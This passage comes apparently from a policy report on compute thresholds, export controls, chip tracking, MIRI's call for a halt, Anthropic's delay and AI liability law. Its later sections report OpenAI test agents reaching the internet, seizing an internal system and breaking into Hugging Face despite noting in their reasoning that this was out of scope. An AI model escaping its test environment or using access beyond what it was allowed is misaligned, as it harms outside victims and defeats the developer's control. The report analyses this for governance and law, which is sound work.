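| How long it takes | As long as the agency needs | A fixed time, with enough staff to meet it |
| What counts as safe | Procedures copied from the leading labs | Published results that a developer can reach in any way |
| Who tests | A few private firms that the applicant chooses | Government staff, or firms that the regulator assigns |
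| What happens after release | Duties that only closed models can meet | Duties adjusted to what each developer controls |

Some of the choices in the right-hand column make the public less safe. An exemption for small developers becomes dangerous if training gets cheap enough for one of them to build a hazardous model. A strict deadline can force an agency to decide before it finishes its tests. Standards based on results need reliable tests, which don't yet exist for misalignment, so a regulator may have to rely on procedures for now and review them often.

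The MONITOR Act leaves stronger state laws in place, so a company that wins over the federal regulator would still have to comply with California's. But the Act also requires approval before release, and a newcomer could run out of money while waiting for it. Because the Act relies on private verifiers, every developer could also end up waiting for the same few firms. More staff and free testing for first-time applicants would reduce both problems without exempting any dangerous model from testing.

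## How would limits on computing power constrain AI companies?

A licensing regulator has to judge whether a model is safe, and nobody yet has a reliable test for misalignment. A regulator that limits computing power, or "compute", has an easier job because it can count chips without knowing anything about the model trained on them.

### Why hardware gives outsiders a hold

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give four reasons to regulate AI through its hardware:

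- Large clusters are easy to detect. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling.
- Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method and failed.
- Officials can count chips and measure their speed.
- Few companies make them. TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips.

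Sastry and colleagues don't think that rules on the use of finished models would be enough. Running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips, and thieves could run a stolen model anywhere. They also worry that future models may pursue unintended goals and spread through networks by themselves. Misalignment is therefore one of their reasons for considering limits on computing power, which require neither access to a model's inner workings nor cooperation from the developer's alignment team. That counts against the critics' strong claim, especially because several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI.

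### How to calculate a threshold

The standard estimate of training computation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters in the model and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in its training. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations each.

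Training a model with 5 × 10^11 parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just above the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act.

Suppose a better training method produces the same ability with half the computation. The new model takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so it falls below the line although it is just as dangerous. FRONTIER's July version would not let officials lower the line to cover it. The European Union's main threshold, 10^25, would still cover it. After four halvings in total, the same ability would take 7.5 × 10^24 operations and fall below that threshold too.

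| Rule | Operations in training | Consequence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act guidelines | 10^23 | Probably a general-purpose model, with documentation duties | In force |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with safety duties | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Reports on new models and serious incidents; safety frameworks from the largest developers | In force |
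| FRONTIER Act, July version | 10^26 | Federal reports, with audits for larger companies | Not law |

The lowest figure is only a guide. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text.

### Reporting and customer checks

Reporting is the mildest tool. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the 10^25 threshold, or of expecting that it will. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* says this duty can begin at the planning stage, because companies reserve computing power long before a large training run. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that the developer can estimate the total computing power used in training from its chip use or from the model's design.

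Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the market and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. But it still relies on developers to measure their own computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the EU, the United States and Britain has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report. Reporting is therefore partly an outside control, since regulators set the threshold and punish breaches, and partly an internal one.

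Cloud providers, which rent out computers, could supply a second count of how much computing power an AI company uses if they had to identify their largest customers, as SB 1047 would have required. Their records would be a weaker check on a company like Google, which trains models in its own data centres.

The American rules now in force restrict access to computing power by customers' nationality. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an export rule that took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

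"Significant" means more than 12 million units on an official scale of chip performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top speed, those chips would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers customers with far too few chips to train a frontier model.

### Export controls and chip location

American policy on chip sales to China has both loosened and tightened this year. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against selling certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Its conditions limited shipments of each product to half the volume sold for use in the United States and required buyers to screen remote users.

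November's rule was stricter, adding licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. But it also formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled exports of some models' parameters.

Congress may soon go further. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that by 3 December the necessary lawmakers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell range to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to track advanced chips after they leave the country. None was law when Faisal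 wrote.

To track a chip's location, a server in a known place can send it a coded challenge and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that it could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

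The law may not require signals at all. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, reads the version that a House committee passed in March as letting the Commerce Department choose periodic inspections instead. Smugglers can prepare for inspections if they know when they are coming, which is why nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits. Even a perfect location check wouldn't show what a chip is being used for.

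These controls show that a government can deny computing power to an AI developer without the developer's consent, but so far the US government has aimed them mainly at Chinese companies. An American lab is free to buy as many chips as it can afford, and it may gain if the controls stop its Chinese competitors from doing the same.

### Caps on training runs

A cap would constrain American developers directly by forbidding anyone to use more than a set amount of computation to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a cap. One would set it at 10^24 operations, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. The model in the worked example would exceed the two lower caps and comply with the others.

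Regulators could enforce a cap by inspecting data centres or by building limits into the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss slowing the connections between chips so that nobody can combine thousands of them for one large training run. They also discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky run before a cluster can start it. They warn that some ideas of this kind still need fundamental research. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to a cap because it would allow limits on what goes into developing a model.

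### Can states check one another?

A country that accepts a cap will want to know that its rivals are complying. Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the problem into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are technically feasible. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras can watch a data centre, and inspectors can rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If doubts remain, inspectors can cut the power. Governments can track new chips from the factory because few factories make them.

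Hidden chips are harder to limit. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located only 15% of the chips through its survey of the largest data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

Small sites are also hard to recognise. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but none of the smaller ones. The first three columns of the table below summarise Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The training times assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's top speed.

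| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large plant, unusual for a building of that size | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-metre container | 10 months | 80 years |

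Someone cheating would therefore need a fairly conspicuous site to break a cap of 10^26 operations within a year, but could break a cap of 10^24 with a container of chips. Lower caps are safer if everyone obeys them, but they are much harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt detection limit rests on one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better, though a state that deliberately hid a site might conceal 10,000 chips or more. They also do not settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

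### What a training threshold misses

Better algorithms will keep lowering the computation needed for a given ability. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) still defends compute thresholds as an indirect but practical measure that lets regulators act early. It proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the limits, using tests of what models can do. The European Commission can already change its threshold without a new law, and can classify a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

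So far, the EU has had more trouble with models above its computing threshold than with those below it. Developers keep using more computing power to train models, and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which was chosen in 2023. Experts and member governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. A fixed threshold can thus cover many unremarkable models and still miss a dangerous one trained efficiently.

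Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, makes this worse. SB 53 and the EU both count such later training towards a model's total computing power, but a small amount of it can add a lot of ability, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025).

A developer can also use less computation for training and more for each answer, by letting the model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which normally takes 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough computation at run time. None of the threshold rules the paper reviews imposes duties based on run-time computation.

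*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training computation *T* and run-time computation *R*:

*a* log *T* + *b* log *R*

If the weights *a* and *b* are equal, a hundredfold increase in *R* makes up for a hundredfold cut in *T*. The formula is hard to turn into law because a developer knows *T* before release but not *R*, which depends on what customers do later.

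Running AI models at large scale still requires many chips, however. Sastry and colleagues point out that most AI computing power already goes to running models. A cloud provider could therefore report any customer who rents an unusually large cluster, whatever the customer uses it for. This would detect an operation running thousands of copies of a model, but not a criminal running a single copy.

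Distributed training poses a similar problem, because a developer can split a run among several data centres. Reinforcement learning is easier to split because the machines need to exchange less information. November's export rule counts data centres as one if they are networked to work as a unit. Regulators can apply the same rule to training if they know about all the sites.

### Surveillance and control of the supply

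To tell AI training from other work, a cloud provider may have to examine how customers use the chips they rent, which could expose personal data and trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues would exempt small-scale computing and develop ways to monitor large clusters without revealing their data. The exemption would protect ordinary users, but it would have to shrink as dangerous models require less computing power to train.

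Compute controls also give power to chip makers. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced on 30 November that some cloud companies outside the United States must adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits. Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, would then also collect the evidence about where they are. It has its own interest in the rules, and Senator Jim Banks accused it of spending $5 million lobbying against an earlier export bill.

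Governments gain even more. A cloud company in Malaysia now needs the US government's permission for chips that an American-owned competitor nearby can buy without a licence. The Chinese government also objects to such controls, and in July it called the three bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Officials who can withhold chips could also favour a domestic company that supports them. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards, regular review of which chips need controls, and restrictions only for risks serious enough to justify acting before any harm occurs. A published cap that applies equally to every developer would leave less room for favouritism than licences granted case by case.

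## Why have some AI safety organisations turned from research to campaigning for a halt?

Some people who want a cap on training runs used to study how to make them safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American non-profit, worked on alignment for most of two decades. It now asks governments to ban training models as powerful as today's best. MIRI explains in its strategy posts how people who see the danger as lying in the model came to demand a remedy from outside the companies.

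### MIRI's change of strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, according to a post MIRI published in January 2024. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded that this was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. Its last big research push began in 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that it had "largely failed".

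Until 2023, MIRI put more hope in a technical solution, despite having made little progress, because a worldwide agreement looked so hard to reach. Then GPT-4 turned out to be more capable, and the public took the danger more seriously, than some of its staff had expected. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* calling for a shutdown was the magazine's most-visited page for a week, and Senate leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI put policy and communications ahead of research. It still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

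The argument for campaigning is that alignment research may not finish in time. Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task, is five years away, and that solving alignment will take thirty. Doubling the speed of alignment research would cut that to fifteen years, which is still ten years too late. Only delaying superintelligence could close a gap that large, and no safety researcher can impose a delay on an employer's competitors. But if alignment would take only eight years, doubling the speed of research would be enough.

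The case for a halt therefore depends heavily on alignment research being slow. In the discussion below the post, one defender of the new strategy admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't believe this. Another reader objected that few people had tried original approaches to alignment, and that science can advance suddenly, as physics did with Einstein. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, also disagreed with the strategy. Thiergart thought MIRI was best at research, and expected persuading decision-makers inside labs to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years.

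In a second post, in May 2024, MIRI said more bluntly that it wanted to convince major powers "to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide". It feared that ordinary lawmaking would reduce its proposals to useless compromises, so it decided to tell policymakers plainly that it expected misaligned AI to kill everyone. It left protests to other groups. More modestly, it asked governments and labs to prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later.

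Yudkowsky and Soares took the same message to the public in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone on Earth, because developers grow these systems through training and nobody knows how to give one a particular goal. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking, though producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

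The new strategy hardly changed the size of MIRI's budget. MIRI (2024) reports spending $5.4 million to $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend about $8 million, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which is now mostly about governance. The communications team grew from what MIRI describes as two people at the start of 2024 to about seven by the end of 2025.

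MIRI's finances have since improved. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) lists $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient Giving's technical grants, and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor. Together with a $3.4 million fundraiser, these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. In 2026 MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis.

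### A treaty that would forbid large training runs

MIRI's governance researchers wrote out the halt they want as a legal text. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. The rules depend on how many operations a training run uses:

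- Below 10^22, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer must get approval and let inspectors monitor the run.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using existing models.

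Owners would also have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site. Running at 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer who hid a cluster of that size would make slow progress as long as training methods stayed the same.

But training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. After three years, training would take a twenty-seventh of the computation, and the same 16 chips could finish it in a little over two months. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Its drafters concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the limits from failing.

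MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains how the halt would be enforced. The United States and China would govern by unanimous agreement, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve each monitored run. A country wanting to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and cooperate with steps to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. Members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or targeted military strikes against a state or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

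MIRI's advice on smaller first steps has varied. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the book, advises against measures that only keep open the option of a later shutdown. Two months later, Scher and colleagues proposed reaching the full treaty in stages because they saw no political will to sign it at once. Their draft appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026.

### What other campaigns have asked for

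The best-known call for a pause was much milder. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. Yudkowsky refused because he thought the letter asked for too little. No leading lab announced a pause.

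In April 2023 FLI followed the letter with a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause*. It recommended outside auditing and certification, regulation of access to computing power, national AI agencies, liability for harm caused by AI, measures against leaks of models, more money for technical safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. Of these seven recommendations, only the research funding is about alignment. The letter had warned of losing control of civilisation, and within three weeks its organisers were asking for most of the outside remedies that critics say such warnings displace.

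FLI also organised a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. The statement contains no threshold or enforcement plan, so people who would disagree about MIRI's treaty can all sign it. The requirement for public support goes beyond alignment, because it would apply even to a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

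FLI is much richer than MIRI because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens in 2021 that were nominally worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It recently signed the September 2026 letter that asked the Senate for binding safety standards.

In October 2024 PauseAI, a protest movement with national branches, demanded that governments pause the training of any system stronger than GPT-4 until developers can make such systems safe and the public can control them democratically (PauseAI, 2024). It wants individual countries to start now, but thinks that only a global pause can last. Taken literally, the demand would now forbid training models weaker than those already in circulation. PauseAI has since reworded its public statement to ask for an international treaty.

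The movement is still small. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run and, when it reviewed its first year, had funding only until mid-2026. PauseAI counted about 500 people at a march in London, which it called the largest AI safety protest yet. PauseAI UK has found that attendance doubles about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would take about four and a half years to grow from 500 to 100,000. PauseAI UK leaves the details of treaties to groups such as MIRI.

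ControlAI, a London-based campaign group, lobbies legislators directly. It wants a ban on superintelligence, but by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its milder request for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

Some campaigners take their demands directly to the companies. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) describes a March protest in which nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI to demand that the leading labs pause development together.

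### When a company slows itself down

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors, and he feared that a more capable group of agents, as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. With today's models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

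Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to slow AI development but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. The essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports the company's two main steps. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

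| Proposal | What would stop | Who would enforce it | When it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4's level | The labs, or governments if the labs refused | After at least six months |
| PauseAI, 2024 | Training beyond GPT-4's level | Governments | When developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
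| MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations and some research | A US-Chinese council and its inspectors | When alignment methods have a long record of success, perhaps after decades |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | Anthropic | In January, or later if Anthropic chooses |

Anthropic's delay is an in-house fix. The company set the standard the next model must meet, will judge whether the model has met it, and can resume whenever it likes.

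The delay also seems to slow AI very little. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model behind this estimate slightly underestimates the effect. A 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These estimates rest on a model of events nobody has yet observed, and they leave out any improvement in the next AI model's safety. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) noted that Anthropic is also moving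 many researchers from capabilities to safety.

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued in September that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled, and pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators he invited into Anthropic to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answered that those supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

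In the November essay, Amodei partly answers this criticism by calling for a law that would let officials block both releases and internal training, and impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. He also thinks states should be free to go further in most areas. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would have required the government to persuade a court before blocking a model, and would have overridden state laws. If the company's lobbyists now support a bill like the one in the essay, that would count against the weak claim that companies resist outside constraints however people describe the harm.

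### Objections to a halt

Amodei opposes a halt partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt by one country alone would fail. They think a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States stopped, and that the next competitor might take a couple of years to catch up if China stopped too. They therefore propose a treaty enforced worldwide.

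Lifland proposes that the United States pause first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Nobody knows whether China would accept either offer. MIRI has collected statements since 2017 in which Chinese officials and prominent figures express willingness to cooperate, though such statements are easy to make.

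Rival states are a problem for Amodei's plan as well. He wants an extra year or two, but writes that American companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Slowing down by a year or two would use up that lead unless export controls held China back or China slowed down too, and he proposes to pursue both.

**Stockpiled hardware** is harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter as factories produce better ones, because the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the world's total. This gives inspectors a reason to look for old chips, but no way to find the million or so that Koopmanschap and Barten think a thorough search could miss. Someone who gathered 1% of those in one place could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in three days. Destroying all AI chips would give other countries much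 more time to react to a violation, but Scher and colleagues decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI.

A long halt would also delay the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some benefits, but they would exempt specialised systems for uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But Amodei expects the largest gains to come from the general systems that the treaty would forbid. MIRI doesn't want to give up those gains forever, and would consider it a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

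Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, but whether it would depends on how much of that risk the halt removes. Many people who care about both preventing extinction and curing disease would refuse a halt that delayed cures by thirty years and lowered the chance only from 10% to 9%. Far more would accept the same delay if the chance fell to 1%.

Enforcing a halt would give governments new powers to track AI researchers, inspect computing sites and decide which ideas people may work on. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, but think the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence soon, since others would see new surveillance without the danger meant to justify it. Scher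 and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards, but the treaty keeps the details of its tests of new models secret by default.

### How far the campaigns answer the critics

MIRI's change of strategy is strong evidence against the claim that people who blame the model will always prefer a technical fix. But MIRI worked mainly on technical solutions for most of two decades, and stopped prioritising them only after its own research had failed and public opinion had begun to shift. Describing the danger as misalignment may therefore affect which remedy people try first, and for how long, without determining which one they eventually choose. If so, the critics are right to worry about timing, because companies became much richer and more powerful during those years.

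The campaigns are also small. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution, an alignment research organisation, is about twenty times MIRI's 2026 budget. By Olson's estimate, four AI companies employ about 373 people in safety roles, almost twice as many as marched in San Francisco. The campaigns show that fear of misalignment can lead people to demand outside control, but not that it usually does.

The same fear also helped create the companies. Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which drew on Yudkowsky's arguments, alarmed Elon Musk, who then set out to build advanced AI himself. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in general AI, helped DeepMind find funding and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.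 Altman has an interest in portraying a leading opponent as an ally, but the early links between safety advocates and the labs are well known.

Anthropic is an even clearer case of the path that critics describe, because worry about misalignment gave Amodei a reason to start a company and make the fixes there. He worked on AI risks in 2016, before the company existed, and says that its founders wanted to show that careful development could succeed commercially, so that competitors would copy it. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

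Amodei and MIRI disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks another year or two could make a great difference, while Scher and colleagues want to be ready for it to take decades. Under MIRI's treaty, governments would keep training runs small during that time, but they would rely largely on alignment researchers to judge when it was safe to lift the limits.

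## Could liability and compulsory insurance discipline AI companies from outside?

An injured person with a lawyer can bring a damages claim in court without waiting for rival powers to agree, as a treaty like MIRI's requires, or for anyone to decide beforehand what makes a model safe. The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 has already led to two lawsuits against OpenAI, both about agents that did things nobody at the company had told them to do. Whether such lawsuits can change how companies build AI depends on what the plaintiffs must prove and whether a company could pay for the worst harm it might cause.

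### What an injured person has to prove

Most injury claims rest on **negligence**. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have, that this caused the harm, and that this general kind of harm was foreseeable. Under a test that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than *P* × *L*, where *P* is the probability of harm that the precaution would have removed and *L* is the size of the harm. If properly isolating a test network costs $2 million and removes a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, the precaution is worth $5 million, so omitting it is careless.

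A plaintiff harmed by a misaligned AI may struggle to name a precaution the developer should have taken. If no known training method would have prevented the agent's behavior, a developer that took the usual steps may not have been negligent, however dangerous its model was. Plaintiffs will often have a stronger case if they point to failures outside the model, such as a test network the agent could escape or alarms that nobody read.

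Duty is also hard to establish when the loss is only financial. American courts generally don't award damages for negligence that costs someone money without injuring them or damaging their property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost customers after a gas leak drove residents from their homes. An agent that breaks into a company's servers may do no physical damage either. Causation is hard to prove because the developer holds the records, and one company may have trained the model while another connected it to tools and a third gave it instructions. Foreseeability is getting easier to prove, since AI companies now publish accounts of their own agents' misconduct.

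In one respect, it is easier to sue a developer over a misaligned agent than over a misused one. The developer can blame a criminal who misuses its model, but may have no one else to blame when an agent acts on its own.

Under **product liability**, the maker of a defective product must pay the people it injures, including bystanders. *Kristie Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a wrongful death complaint, alleges defective design and failure to warn, and adds negligence claims in case those fail. Lawyers call this liability strict, but in many American states a plaintiff alleging a design defect must show that a safer, practical design existed, and so again faces the problem of naming the precaution.

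Courts must also accept that the software is a product, not a service or a form of speech. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and the suicide of a 14-year-old. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) cites a journalist who called the ruling AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). All these cases concern a product that people were using. Product liability would probably not cover the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI was testing its hacking agents internally and had not sold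 them to anyone.

**Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities** applies even when nobody was careless and nothing was defective. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. The owner pays however careful they were, because the activity is uncommon and remains dangerous even with care. Training a frontier model fits that description better than using one, since only a handful of companies train them and a great many people use them. But American courts have been slow to recognise new activities as abnormally dangerous, and the plaintiff would still have to prove causation.

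### The lawsuits over the Hugging Face breach

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. The agents had not hacked LASST, so it cites the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach, which a court could easily find too slight. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group acted because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not. Liability can't deter AI companies if their victims don't sue, and a victim in the same industry may have commercial reasons not to.

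LASST alleges that OpenAI broke a state law against knowingly entering computer systems without permission. The complaint cites evidence that some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical" in their written reasoning. A court might not treat an agent's reasoning as its developer's knowledge, so LASST also alleges that employees or officers knew what was happening or were wilfully blind to it (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

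The dates in the complaint may matter more than the agents' reasoning. The complaint alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May and seized control of an internal system by 26 June. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If this account is right, the company had a clear warning before the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

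Under a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The law therefore wouldn't stop jurors from shifting blame from the AI to the victim or user, as some did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment.

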